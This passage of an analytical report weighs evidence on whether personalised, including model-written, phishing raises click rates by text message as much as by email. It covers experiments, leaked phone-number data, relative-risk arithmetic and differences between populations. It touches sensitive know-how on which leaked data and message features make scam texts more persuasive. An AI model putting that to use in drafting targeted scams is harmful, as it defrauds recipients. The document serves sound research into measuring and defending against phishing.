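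### Claims that texts get many more clicks

Security companies often say that people respond to texts much more than to emails. According to Proofpoint's *Holiday Scams Drive SMS Phishing Attacks*, people open 98% of text messages, 90% of them within three minutes, and click through eight times as often as with email phishing.

The factor of eight is possible only where few people click on emails. In Sommestad and Karlzén's meta-analysis, an average of 17% of recipients fell for generic emails, and eight times that would be 136%. The 98% open rate is also hard to check, because the sender of an ordinary SMS can't see whether anyone opened it.

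More recent figures show a much smaller difference. Verizon, a US telecoms company that publishes an annual report on data breaches, found in 2026 that the median click rate in simulated attacks was 40% higher by phone than by email. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives the rates as 2% by phone and 1.4% by email. The article is an announcement by Keepnet, which supplied some of the data, but the rates match Verizon's own summary.

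Verizon's 40% combines texts with voice calls, so it is not an estimate for texts alone. According to PhishingBox, which sells phishing simulations, the phone group also includes emails that ask the recipient to call a number. Verizon had difficulty finding companies that run simulations by voice or text, and those that do may train their staff more than others. If so, the true effect of the channel could be larger. The 2% is far below the 18% among volunteers in the live text experiment, so the choice of people and messages seems to matter more than the channel.

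Comparisons of phones with computers have a similar problem. Fortune (2019) reported Verizon's finding that mobile devices accounted for 18% of clicks on phishing emails, and presented this as a sign that phones are a threat. It is hard to interpret the figure without knowing what share of the emails people read on phones. If the share was 10%, people were about twice as likely to click on an email they read on a phone as on one they read on a computer, but if it was 40%, they were only a third as likely.

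Legitimate messages could provide better evidence without deceiving anyone. A survey organisation could randomly assign people to be invited by text or by email, and include a personal detail, such as their occupation, in a random half of the invitations in each channel. But people might react differently to personal details from an organisation they know than to those from a stranger.

### Less room for personal details

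A single SMS holds 160 characters in the basic alphabet, though phones can join several into a longer text, so a model has less room for personal details than in an email. The shorter length should not affect the base rate much, because a generic story can be short, but it could lower the relative risk if each added detail makes a message more convincing.

The email experiments suggest that little would be lost by shortening the message. At Braunschweig, longer profiles did not lead to more clicks. Choosing a story that suits someone may take only one fact, such as their job, which easily fits in a text. This is an inference from email, because neither of the main text-message experiments compared short messages with long ones.

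### Small screens and quick reactions

Texts give people less to check than emails do. Faklaris points out that texts lack a subject line and full sender address, and that small screens make links harder to inspect. This should raise the base rate of clicking, since both generic and personalised fakes become harder to recognise. Like the general mistrust of texts, the lack of cues could make personalisation more or less effective.

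However, some of these cues are also missing when people read email on a phone. Faklaris notes that Gmail showed the sender's exact address and a verification mark on a computer but not in its iPhone app. Some participants in the email experiments probably used phones, so the results may already include part of the effect of missing cues.

Faklaris also argues that people read and answer texts more readily because texts seem personal and urgent, and because constant phone use makes quick responses a habit. This should raise the base rate too. People who read quickly might miss the details that make a story fit, which would lower the relative risk, but they might also miss a model's mistakes, which would raise it.

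These arguments come mainly from research on how people use phones, not from experiments that compared clicks on texts and emails. Some figures even suggest that people fall for texts less often. Faklaris notes that about 15% to 18% of people fell for simulated smishing in two studies from 2023, compared with 52% who said they would click on phishing links in a study from 2010. The studies are 13 years apart and used different methods, so they don't show that texts are less effective than emails, but a higher base rate for texts is not yet established either.

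### An unknown number instead of an address

An SMS carries only the message, a sender ID and a time. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025) takes its sender IDs from 1.35 million reports that mobile users in the United Kingdom made to their network over four months in 2024. Of the sender IDs behind scam texts, 92% were phone numbers, 7% were names or other short codes with letters, and the rest were email addresses and short numeric codes.

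An unknown number should lower the base rate of clicks, because it doesn't help confirm who sent the message. Its effect on the relative risk is less clear. A personal detail may be the only reason to believe a text from an unknown number, but it can also seem suspicious. In the interviews for *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, one participant wanted to know how the sender had got their number, and another asked why a shop would have it. Seven of the 25 participants said that a familiar or plausible sender made a text more convincing. The printed texts showed no phone number, so participants were reacting to the person or company named in the message.

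The WhatsApp role-play by Gupta and colleagues suggests that people don't always notice when a number and a name don't match. One message came from an unknown number but used the name of a friend already in the participant's contacts. It was clearly fake, because the phone should have displayed the friend's name. Another message used the name of a friend who wasn't in the contacts, so it could have been genuine. The same number of participants said they would click or reply to each message. People might be more careful with messages from their real friends, whose writing style they know.

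### Messages in an existing thread

Phones group texts by sender, so a fraudulent text with a company's name as its sender ID can appear below the company's genuine messages. Recipients would then have good reason to trust even a generic text. This should raise the base rate. It would probably also lower the relative risk, because a personal detail adds less to a message that people already believe.

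Neither of the main text-message experiments tested whether clicking changes when a scam text appears below earlier messages in the same thread. Agarwal and colleagues found that scammers use sender names that differ slightly from those of real banks and delivery companies. A text from a slightly different name would normally appear in a new thread, so scammers would have to persuade people without any earlier messages above it.

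### When people reply instead of clicking

Many scam texts contain no link. Of the 213,659 different scam texts that Agarwal and colleagues identified, 167,024 (78%) had none, and many of these tried to get the recipient to reply or call. The true share may be lower, because the researchers left another 123,428 suspicious texts with links unclassified. If all of these were scams, only about half of the total would have no link. Users also report only the texts that get past the network's filters, which may be better at stopping those with links.

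People may be about as willing to reply as to click. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference in response between texts meant to get a click and texts meant to get a reply (p = 0.64), although the stories in the texts also differed.

If the recipient replies, a language model can continue the conversation and personalise later messages with whatever the recipient mentions, so the sender needs no information in advance. "Wrong number" scams, the most common type in the British reports, work this way. The first text seems to be for someone else, so it can be the same for everybody.

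The ease of replying therefore doesn't have to change the base rate or the relative risk of clicks on a first text, but it means these measures can miss the effect of personalisation. Suppose two senders use the same opening text and get the same number of replies, but one uses a model that adapts to each answer and gets twice as many people to send money. Comparing clicks on the first text would show no difference. Rahman and colleagues told people about the study as soon as they responded, so their experiment could not measure what happens later in a conversation.

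### How often a phone number leads to a person

The researchers at Braunschweig started with work email addresses and found public information linked to 52% of them. A work address usually identifies the employer and often contains the person's name. In *Detecting and Characterizing SMS Spearphishing Attacks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues regard this as a fundamental difference between email and SMS. A phone number contains no name, so anyone who wants to personalise a text must get the name from somewhere else.

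Researchers disagree about how hard it is to identify someone from a mobile number. *Systematically Searching for Identity-Related Information in the Internet with OSINT Tools* (2024) concludes that hardly any online services link a mobile number to a name or an email address. But in 2015, Gupta and colleagues found a name for 62% of 1.16 million random Indian numbers, though they found an employer for only 9% and friends for about 10%. Some of the numbers were probably not in use, so the shares among actual phone users would have been higher. However, Facebook has since closed off some of the information they used.

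The difference between 62% and 9% matters because a name alone seems to add little, and choosing a story that suits someone's work requires more information than their name.

Leaked data can fill some of this gap. In 2021, someone published personal information about more than 500 million Facebook users, collected from the site in 2019. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) found 488 million valid phone numbers in the leak. Almost every entry included a name, and most also listed details such as employer, education or place of residence. Of the leaked numbers, 58% still had a WhatsApp account.

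The leak contained 42% of the active WhatsApp numbers in Saudi Arabia, 39% in Italy, 26% in France and 14% in the United States. A sender with access to several leaks could have information about more people.

WhatsApp profiles give an attacker less information for personalising a message. Worldwide, 57% of accounts had a public photo and 29% had a public line of text, often one of the app's default phrases. In a large sample of photos from North American numbers, about two-thirds showed a recognisable human face. A photo may reveal someone's approximate age, but rarely where they work or what they are expecting.

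### Details about the wrong person

Information linked to a phone number can be out of date. Someone who was working for a company in 2019 may have left, and the number may have a new owner. *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers in the United States* (Lee and Narayanan, Princeton University, 2021) reports that people in the United States give up 35 million phone numbers a year, most of which later go to somebody else. Lee and Narayanan looked up 259 numbers available to new customers and found personal information about previous owners for 171 (66%).

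A new customer with one of those numbers could receive a text with a stranger's name, so a match can be wrong. The sample included only available numbers, so it does not show how often this happens across all phone users. The WhatsApp accounts still linked to 58% of leaked numbers may also belong to different people.

Such mistakes would lower the relative risk. Suppose texts with correct details get 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones, and texts with wrong details get half as many. If one match in five is wrong, the average relative risk among people with a match would be 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 1.5.

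### How missing data reduces the effect

If a sender has information about only some of the people on a list, the rest must receive a generic text. Let p be the share of people with usable information and r the relative risk among them. If everyone is equally likely to click on a generic text, the relative risk for the whole list is

1 + p(r − 1)

The table uses the Braunschweig value of 1.8 for r and assumes that all the information is correct:

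| List | Information | Share of the list | Relative risk for the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braunschweig email addresses | Public information | 52% | 1.4 |
| Italian WhatsApp numbers | Entry in the Facebook leak | 39% | 1.3 |
| US WhatsApp numbers | Entry in the Facebook leak | 14% | 1.1 |
| Random Indian numbers (2015) | Employer | 9% | 1.1 |

With the American or Indian numbers, personalisation would add only about 10% to total clicks, even if it worked as well on each person as it did by email. Texting only people with a match would avoid this reduction but reach far fewer people.

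### Personalised texts before chatbots

Some senders of real scam texts already had personal information about the recipients. Liu and colleagues studied 31.96 million fraudulent texts that a Chinese security app flagged between December 2019 and March 2020. They checked a random sample of 50,000 by hand and found personal information in 1,196 (2.4%). Their software then found 90,801 personalised texts in the whole collection (0.3%). If the sample was representative, the collection contained about 760,000, so the software probably missed most of them.

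Even 2.4% is a small share. Senders may have lacked the data or thought personalisation was not worth the effort. The figures predate chatbots and come from users of one app, so the share could be different now.

The details in these texts also differed from those in the email experiments. Besides names, they included flight information, licence plates, bank cards and identity numbers. Like the card digits that convinced one interviewee, these are private details that a language model can't normally find on the web. A simple template can insert a flight number as well as a model can, so if such leaked data makes texts more effective, most of the gain comes from the data.

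### Is the gain smaller by text?

The best argument for a smaller gain from personalisation is that a phone number is less likely than a work email address to lead to useful information, and some of the matches are wrong. A higher base rate could also reduce the relative risk. If the odds ratio from Braunschweig stayed constant while the base rate rose from 5.9% to 18%, the relative risk would fall from 1.8 to 1.6.

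The main argument against applying the email results to texts is that a text gives people little else to judge by. A correct name or employer may seem like better evidence that a message is genuine when the phone number reveals nothing about its owner. But in the WhatsApp role-play by Gupta and colleagues, adding a name raised intended clicks and replies by about the same factor as personalisation raised real clicks in the larger email experiments.

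When recipients' details are correct, there is no good reason to expect personalisation to increase clicks much more or less by text than by email. Across a whole list of phone numbers, the increase is probably smaller than by email, unless the list includes names and employers, as the leaked list did.

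## Who receives the message

Scam texts can reach anyone with a phone, whereas most of the email experiments took place at universities. Suppose 5% of students click on a generic text and 9% on a personalised one, a relative risk of 1.8. If 10% of pensioners click on the generic text and 18% on the personalised one, they click more often than students, but the relative risk is the same. If the pensioners' rates are instead 10% and 12%, they still click more often than students, but personalisation has much less effect, with a relative risk of 1.2.

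The fourth assumption is that the effect holds in a different population. It fails only if the relative risk differs between groups, which few experiments have tested. Most research on recipients is instead about whether some people fall for phishing more often than others.

### Age

*Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (Baki and Verma, 2021) reviewed 82 papers, 26 of which tested for an effect of age. Fourteen found no significant effect, nine found that younger people were more vulnerable, and two found that older people were. In the remaining study, the result depended on sex.

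Baki and Verma pooled the results and found that older people were better at detecting phishing. But they could calculate an effect size for only six studies, and they excluded at least one of those as an outlier.

The results conflict partly because "older" means different things in different studies. The nine studies in which younger people did worse include one of children aged 8 to 13 and another whose participants had an average age of 21, and neither provides evidence about pensioners. According to *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, the common use of student samples has made the effect of age hard to determine.

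Counting studies also gives each one the same weight, regardless of its size. One of the two studies that found older people more vulnerable had 56,365 participants, while one that found no difference had 21.

Results may also depend on whether people receive emails or only judge examples. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) note that earlier field experiments consistently found older people more vulnerable, while laboratory results were mixed. In their experiment, 182 adults aged 18 to 90 received 60 simulated phishing emails at home over 30 days. Older participants were more susceptible both at home and in a laboratory test. But the correlation between the two tests was only 0.21, so the laboratory score explained about 4% of the variation in behaviour at home.

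The home score counted how many of three actions a person took at least once: opening an email, clicking a link and submitting information. This total can't show at which step age mattered. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* cites evidence that younger people are more susceptible at early stages, such as opening an email, and older people at later ones, such as visiting the phishing site. Researchers who count different actions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about age.

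### Sex, experience and ethnicity

Most studies find no clear difference between men and women. Of the 35 that Baki and Verma reviewed, 24 found no significant difference, nine found women more vulnerable and one found men more vulnerable. The pooled result, from up to 19 studies, favoured men, but the gap varied widely between studies (I² = 84%). In a later test, 6,938 faculty and staff at George Mason University received three simulated phishing emails over three weeks. *Experimental Investigation of Demographic Factors Related to Phishing Susceptibility* reports significant effects of age but only marginally significant differences between men and women.

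Experience has a more consistent effect. Most studies in Baki and Verma's review found that people who knew more about computers or security did better, although the pooled result was borderline (p = 0.051). In Bullée's experiment with a personalised opening, employees with longer service did better, while age and sex made no significant difference.

Sommestad and Karlzén counted 116 tests of recipients' traits in field experiments. Of these, 67 found no significant effect and six had mixed results. Many more tests were significant than the six or so that chance alone would produce if no trait mattered, but the significant results often contradicted each other. Of 11 tests of self-reported security knowledge, five found that it helped, one found that it made people more susceptible, and five found no significant effect.

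The 67 tests without a significant effect are weak evidence that traits don't matter, because many of the studies were small. The median sample was 248 people. If half of them had a true click rate of 20% and the other half 25%, the study would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the difference.

Sommestad and Karlzén also found that people fell for similar shares of emails in university studies (23% on average, 95% interval 19% to 27%) and in other settings (18%, 15% to 21%). The emails also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think university results greatly underestimate the base rate elsewhere.

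The main evidence on text messages comes from the live experiment by Rahman and colleagues. In it, participants aged 18 to 24 had significantly lower odds of responding than those aged 25 to 34, and African American and Mexican American participants had higher odds than white participants. Participants who used their phones for 11 to 20 hours a week had higher odds than those who used them for 6 to 10.

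These differences are unreliable because they are based on only 35 replies and calls. The researchers analysed six characteristics, most divided into several categories, but a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten responses for each effect, so 35 would be enough for only three or four. A few people in a small category could easily have produced a significant result. All the texts were generic, so the experiment also can't show whether personalisation works better on any of these groups.

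### Older people and model-written emails

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent model-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people clicked (11%, 95% interval 7% to 18%). The click rate per email was 4.5% (12 of 268).

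The paper describes no comparison group, such as younger recipients or people sent human-written emails. Readers therefore can't conclude from the 11% that older people are more vulnerable or that models make phishing more effective.

The emails also contained little personal detail. Reuters, which collaborated on the experiment, reports that the researchers used nine emails for all 108 people (Carrier Management, 2025). The example in the paper is a template with a space for the recipient's name. Four of the nine emails got no clicks, so the average depends heavily on which emails the researchers chose.

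In an earlier experiment by Heiding's team, university volunteers received emails based on research about them. The older volunteers received messages without personal detail, which may be why they clicked so much less. The experiment with older volunteers did not test personalisation, so the 11% is not evidence that older people resist it.

Older people can be very likely to respond when a message seems to come from someone they know. Lukins, Chitare and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Overrides Caution*, sent such an email to members of the public. Of the 21 people aged 65 and over, 90% entered personal information on a fake website, compared with 65% of the 20 people aged 18 to 25. Older people were 1.4 times as likely to do so, but with so few participants the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 2.0. The abstract mentions no generic email for comparison, so the result doesn't show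 how much a familiar sender increases responses.

A mock scam with a different pretext had a much lower response rate. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, researchers posed as a fictitious government agency asking about a problem with retirement benefits. Of the older adults they contacted, 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of those gave personal information, while 68.5% did not engage. The three experiments measured different actions, but their rates ranged from about 11% to 90%, so a single rate for "older people" would probably be of little use in a forecast.

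### Does personalisation work better on some people?

To test whether personalisation affects some groups more than others, researchers need to send both generic and personalised messages to at least two groups. Only 14 of the 140 tests that Sommestad and Karlzén collected concerned interactions, which are effects that depend on a combination of message, recipient and situation. The 14 include tests of personalisation itself, because they treat it as a match between message and recipient. Only one of the six tests of interactions involving the recipient's sex, the sender and the content gave a clear result.

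The best evidence that groups respond differently to the same features comes from a 2019 study by Lin and colleagues. According to *Age Related Vulnerabilities to Social Engineering Attacks*, by Rocha, Yang and colleagues, 100 adults aged 18 to 37 and 58 adults aged 62 to 89 received a simulated phishing email every day for 21 days, while a browser plugin recorded the web addresses they visited. According to Baki and Verma's summary, older women were more susceptible than the other participants. Older people were most susceptible to emails that appealed to the wish to return a favour, and younger people to emails about something in short supply.

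Age may therefore affect which message works best. But Lin and colleagues compared persuasion techniques, not generic and personalised emails. Their result makes it plausible that the effect of a personal detail also varies with age, but it doesn't show whether the effect is larger for older or younger people.

Burda, Chotza and colleagues ran their experiment at both a university and a consultancy, which allows a more direct test. The relative risk for adding a first name was 1.7 times as high at the university as at the consultancy, but the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5. The name's effect could therefore have been smaller at the university than at the consultancy, or much larger.

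In the Australian study *Phishing risks in a university student community* (2020), researchers recruited 138 students during orientation week and sent them generic, tailored and individually targeted emails over several months. They found no association between students' susceptibility and their sex, their computer skills or the type of email. However, 138 people are too few to detect a moderate effect of personalisation, let alone a difference in that effect between men and women.

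A proper test would have to be very large. Suppose the click rate for generic emails is 10% in two groups, and personalisation raises it to 15% in one and 20% in the other. Researchers would need about 2,600 people for each version of the email in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these relative risks (1.5 and 2). The total would be more than 10,000 people, which is more than the Braunschweig experiment included.

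### People with public profiles

People whose details a sender can find may click more or less often than everyone else. At Braunschweig, they clicked on generic emails 1.6 times as often as other employees.

The formula for a whole list's relative risk, 1 + p(r − 1), assumed that everyone was equally likely to click on a generic message. In it, p was the share of people with usable information and r was the relative risk among them. If these people click on generic messages at a different rate from everyone else, p must instead be their share of the clicks on a generic message, because only those clicks increase by the factor r. People with profiles made up 52% of the Braunschweig employees but would have produced about 64% of the clicks if everyone had received a generic email. With r at 1.8, the relative risk for the whole list would be 1.5 instead of 1.4.

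The people on a list of phone numbers whose details are easiest to find may also be the most experienced internet users. If so, they may click less often than average on generic texts, and personalisation would then add fewer clicks to the total than their share of the list suggests.

None of the employees without a profile received a personalised email in the Braunschweig experiment, so it also can't show how they would have responded to one. If a sender obtained their details from leaked data, the relative risk could be higher or lower than 1.8. People who have published little about themselves might be more impressed, or more alarmed, that a stranger knows where they work. Czybik and colleagues had no demographic information about the employees and caution against applying the click rates to other institutions or groups.

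### People who volunteer

Unlike the targets of a scam, volunteers have chosen to take part in a study. Heiding and Lermen suggest that their participants may have been unusually cautious because they knew they were in an email study and received several emails within a few days. Members of a computer club may also know more about phishing than other people their age.

Volunteering could change the relative risk as well as the click rates. Volunteers who expect messages from researchers may click on generic and personalised ones alike, which would make personalisation look less effective. If taking part makes them suspicious mainly of generic messages, personalisation would look more effective. To measure the effect of volunteering, researchers would have to send the same generic and personalised messages to volunteers and to people who had not signed up.

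### Two decades of fraud and warnings

People may respond differently now than in the early experiments. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers 95 simulated campaigns that sent almost three million emails at six institutions. The median click rate was 23.5% in 2011 and 10.2% in 2018.

This fall in click rates doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the wider public, because the employees had been practising on simulated phishing emails. The median click rate was 25.1% in an institution's first five campaigns and 13.4% after its tenth. The mix of institutions and emails may also have changed from year to year. Most people receive no simulated phishing at work, so their click rates may have fallen less.

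The researchers excluded six targeted campaigns, so the figures don't show how the effect of personalisation changed. A lower base rate alone would not change that effect much. If the odds ratio from Braunschweig applied in both years, the fall from 23.5% to 10.2% would raise the relative risk only from about 1.55 to 1.7.

Warnings could have a larger effect if they changed how people interpret personal details. For example, someone who has received several data-leak notices may assume that scammers know their job title, and stop treating seeing it in a message as a sign that the message is genuine.

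In *Spot the Scam* (2026), younger and older adults became more cautious about emails after being taught about scams, but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. If public warnings work the same way, they should reduce clicks on generic and personalised messages alike.

Young people may still trust messages from familiar names much as they did twenty years ago. In a 2005 experiment at Indiana University, emails from a supposed friend had a success rate of 72%. Twenty years later, 65% of the young adults tested by Lukins and colleagues entered personal information. The later group had only 20 people, so its true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 82%, and the two experiments used different emails.

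### Who loses money

Older people report larger losses to fraud, but that doesn't show that they click more. According to FBI figures cited by Heiding and Lermen, more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over lost nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, based on reported losses. For 2021, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite FBI figures of 92,371 older victims and $1.7 billion in losses. The number of victims rose by about 60% between those years, while the average loss rose by about 80%, from $18,000 to $33,000. More clicking could explain the increase in victims, but not the increase in the average loss.

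*Spot the Scam* cites median losses of $1,000 for people aged 70 and over and $550 for young adults in 2022. These medians cover only people who reported a fraud, so they leave out everyone who ignored a message or lost money without reporting it. Older people may also have more savings to lose. The figures include many kinds of fraud, so they can't show which age groups receive the most scam texts or click on them most often.

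### Which populations the experiments cover

| Recipients | What the experiments compared |
|---|---|
| University staff | Generic and personalised emails, including ones written by models |
| University students | Generic and personalised emails, in small groups |
| Consultancy employees | Emails with and without a first name or other small details |
| Older adults | Responses to particular scams, with no generic and personalised versions of the same message |
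| Volunteers' phones | Different generic texts |

The evidence on personalisation by language models comes mainly from experiments on people who work or study at universities. The relative risk from these experiments is a reasonable starting point for other office workers whose job details are public. It is a guess for retired people, manual workers and people without a job, because details about work may be unavailable or irrelevant to them. None of the experiments tested whether details about their families, homes or purchases would have a similar effect.

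## From clicks in experiments to clicks in real campaigns

The fifth assumption is that clicks in experiments represent clicks in real campaigns. Researchers know how many messages they sent in an experiment and how many people clicked. In a real campaign, only the sender has both numbers, and a click is just one step towards what the sender wants.

### From a message sent to money lost

For a scam text to succeed, it has to arrive, and the recipient has to notice it, click the link and enter something useful on the page that opens, such as a password or a card number. The sender then has to turn that information into money or access before somebody stops them. A stolen password is often not enough. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) states that multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, blocks over 99% of unauthorised access attempts.

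Suppose a sender tries a generic and a personalised text on 100,000 people each:

| Step | Generic | Personalised | Ratio of the step's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100,000 | 100,000 | |
| Delivered | 80,000 | 60,000 | 0.75 |
| Noticed | 60,000 | 45,000 | 1.0 |
| Clicked | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2.0 |
| Entered information | 2,000 | 2,100 | 0.7 |
| Lost money | 400 | 420 | 1.0 |

Personalisation doubles the click rate per delivered text, from 5% to 10%, but adds only 20 victims. Multiplying the ratios gives 0.75 × 1.0 × 2.0 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.05, a 5% gain in victims per text sent. Fewer personalised texts might arrive because the sender relies on an old list of names and numbers. Fewer clickers might continue after clicking because a personal detail made doubtful people curious without convincing them. Either ratio could also be above 1. At Braunschweig, for example, the personalised emails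 were more likely to arrive than the generic ones.

If one group clicks more often than another, it may not also give away more passwords. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 10,929 employees of a Dutch ministry, in which men were about 4 percentage points more likely than women to click but not significantly more likely to give away a password. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked passwords and reports of phishing as well as clicks.

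### Warnings before an experiment

The ministry experiment measured how much preparation reduces clicking. In December 2015, all the employees received the same email about a supposed storage limit, with a link to a page that asked for their password. Over the previous weeks, about a quarter had received three emails of advice on phishing. Another quarter had received an earlier simulated phishing email and, later that day, a message explaining that it was fake. The rest were split between a group that had received both and a control group that had received neither. Baillon and colleagues assigned whole working units to the groups so that close colleagues would get the same treatment.

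About a third of the control group clicked. The advice lowered the click rate by 7 percentage points and the earlier simulated email by 9. Preparation also made people who clicked less likely to go on:

| Preparation | Entered a password, of those who clicked | Entered a password, of all recipients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 22% |
| Advice | 64% | 16% |
| Earlier simulated email | 58% | 14% |
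| Both | 54% | 13% |

The researchers did not record what people typed, so some of the passwords may have been false. They may also have underestimated the effect of preparation. After the first simulated email, one division posted an online notice saying the email was fake, which employees in the control group could also read. Excluding that division raises the estimated effect of the advice on clicking from 6 to 8 points, after adjusting for differences between employees.

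The advice did not mention a coming test, so it was similar to the warning that staff at Braunschweig received a week before the experiment there. If that warning also prevented about a fifth of clicks, the click rate for the models' personalised emails would have been about 13% without it, instead of 10.4%.

A warning changes the relative risk only if it reduces clicks on generic and personalised emails by different proportions. The ministry experiment can't show whether this happens, because everyone received the same generic email. Suppose the Braunschweig warning prevented a fifth of the clicks on generic emails and none of those on personalised ones. The relative risk without a warning would then be about 1.4 instead of 1.8. If the warning instead prevented a fifth of the clicks on personalised emails and none of those on generic ones, the relative risk without it would be about 2.3.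 Advice like the ministry's may well prevent a larger share of clicks on generic emails. It explained how to recognise phishing, and the simulated email contained deliberate mistakes, such as a misspelt sender address, that a careful personalised email might not contain.

An experiment without a warning is not necessarily more realistic, since banks, employers and the police regularly warn people about scam texts.

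### Filters, volunteers and link scanners

When researchers let their emails bypass the spam filter, clicks per message sent rise, but the rate per delivered message should hardly change. Bypassing the filter distorts the relative risk per message sent if the filter would normally stop a larger share of one kind of message than of the other. According to Agarwal and colleagues, phone networks use fingerprinting software to detect fraudulent texts, and identical texts are probably easier to recognise. If filters stopped half of the generic texts and a fifth of the personalised ones, a relative risk of 1.8 per delivered text would become 1.8 × 0.8 / 0.5, or about 2.9, per text sent. Some of that advantage would come from the varied wording rather than the personal details.

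Filters also affected the experiment with 101 university volunteers. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the 2024 preprint on that experiment, reports that many email programs blocked the spam the researchers wanted to use as the control email, so they made it less suspicious until every program they tested accepted it. This change may have raised the control group's click rate and lowered the ratio between the groups.

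The volunteers were also expecting marketing emails tailored to their background, which may have raised clicks on the personalised emails most. If so, the ratio is too high for people who have not signed up for anything.

Security software can open the links in a message to check them, and a website may record these visits as clicks. These false clicks always raise the measured rate, and they pull the relative risk towards 1 if scanners check generic and personalised messages equally often. Suppose people click on 4% of generic and 8% of personalised emails, a relative risk of 2. If scanners open the links in 3% of the emails that nobody clicks, the measured rates are 6.9% and 10.8%, and the relative risk falls to about 1.6. Counting only people who enter information on the page would largely avoid this problem.

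### Repeated tests of the same employees

Many employers test the same people repeatedly. The university employees that Hydari and colleagues studied each received an average of ten simulated phishing emails in less than four years. Those who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Part of this gap comes from lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking, together with the training page it opened, raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

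This may be compatible with the ministry experiment, in which an earlier simulated email made people click less. Baillon and colleagues compared employees who had received an earlier email with employees who had not, while Hydari and colleagues compared clickers with non-clickers among employees who had all received one. A test can make employees more careful on average even if it does nothing for those who fail it.

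Changes in click rates over time are a poor measure of the effect of practice. In the ministry groups that received two simulated emails, about 15% of people clicked on the first and more than 20% on the second, even though practice had lowered their click rate compared with the control group. The second email may have been harder to recognise, and the researchers waited longer before revealing that it was fake.

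Repeated testing should therefore lower click rates in most cases. It can also distort the relative risk by making personalisation look more effective than it is for people who have not been tested repeatedly. Staff who have seen many generic simulations may recognise another one but not a personalised email. However, Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked before were more likely to click again when successive emails used similar persuasive cues.

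### What records of real scams can show

User reports contain the wording of texts that got past the filters. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the scams in the British reports by type and by the lure they used. Researchers could also sort the texts into generic and personalised, as Liu and colleagues did with texts that a Chinese security app flagged. But a report shows only that somebody received a text and distrusted it. It doesn't show how many other people received the text or clicked, and a more convincing text may even get fewer reports.

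Reports may also come mainly from a small group of people. In the university campaigns, employees reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. Those who had reported one email reported the next one 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else.

Phone networks' counts of blocked texts contain no information about clicks, because they cover only the step before delivery. They could help show whether filters stop a larger share of generic texts than of personalised ones, but only alongside an estimate of how many of each kind got through.

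Records seized or leaked from scammers could be more useful. A log of sent messages shows the number of recipients, and a fake website's log records visits and the information people entered. Researchers would need both logs to calculate a click-through rate. To compare generic with personalised texts, they would also need to know which wording each visitor had received.

Totals for a whole criminal service are much harder to interpret. According to Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), a phishing service called Tycoon2FA generated tens of millions of emails a month and was linked to nearly 100,000 organisations compromised since 2023. If it sent 20 million emails a month for two years, that is about one compromised organisation per 4,800 emails. This is not a click rate, because filters blocked many of the emails, several people in one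 organisation may have clicked, and many clicks probably didn't lead to a compromise.

Official loss figures describe the last step, when victims lose money. Agarwal and colleagues cite losses of $470 million to text scams in the United States in 2024. Other totals cover more than text scams. The FBI's annual report combines phishing by text, voice and email, and a British total of more than £162 million for 2024 covers payments that victims authorised after being deceived through any telecommunications channel.

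Comparable figures for 2025 and 2026 could show whether losses rose as language models improved, but not why they rose. Losses double if scammers send twice as many texts, if each victim loses twice as much, or if twice as many people click. A national total also combines losses from generic and personalised texts.

Surveys count people instead of messages. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that one in ten people fall victim to suspicious texts. If someone receives 50 scam texts and has a 0.2% chance of falling for each one, their chance of falling for at least one is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%. A 10% victim rate can therefore correspond to a per-message rate 50 times lower.

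Companies that monitor attacks could publish more useful measures. Microsoft (2026) includes among the key figures from its latest *Digital Defense Report* the share of voice phishing attacks that kept the victim on the line long enough for the deception to begin. A similar measure for texts would be clicks per delivered text, reported separately for generic and personalised texts.

### Where the 54% figure comes from

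Some figures that seem to describe real attacks come from experiments. In its 2025 report, Microsoft said that "AI-automated" phishing emails had a click-through rate of 54%, compared with 12% for standard attempts. These are the rates from the experiment with 101 volunteers.

The two click rates Microsoft gives almost certainly come from the preprint, although Microsoft does not cite a source for them. The percentages and the term "AI-automated" both match the preprint. Microsoft also cites it in an endnote to another claim in the same paragraph, that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

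Readers could easily mistake these figures for Microsoft's own observations. The report covers the year to June 2025 and describes the more than 100 trillion security signals the company processes each day. A Microsoft leaflet prints the 54% beside the percentage of 15.9 billion monitored account-creation attempts that bots made. The trade press repeated the comparison. According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, which cites The Register, AI-generated emails are 4.5 times more likely to fool recipients.

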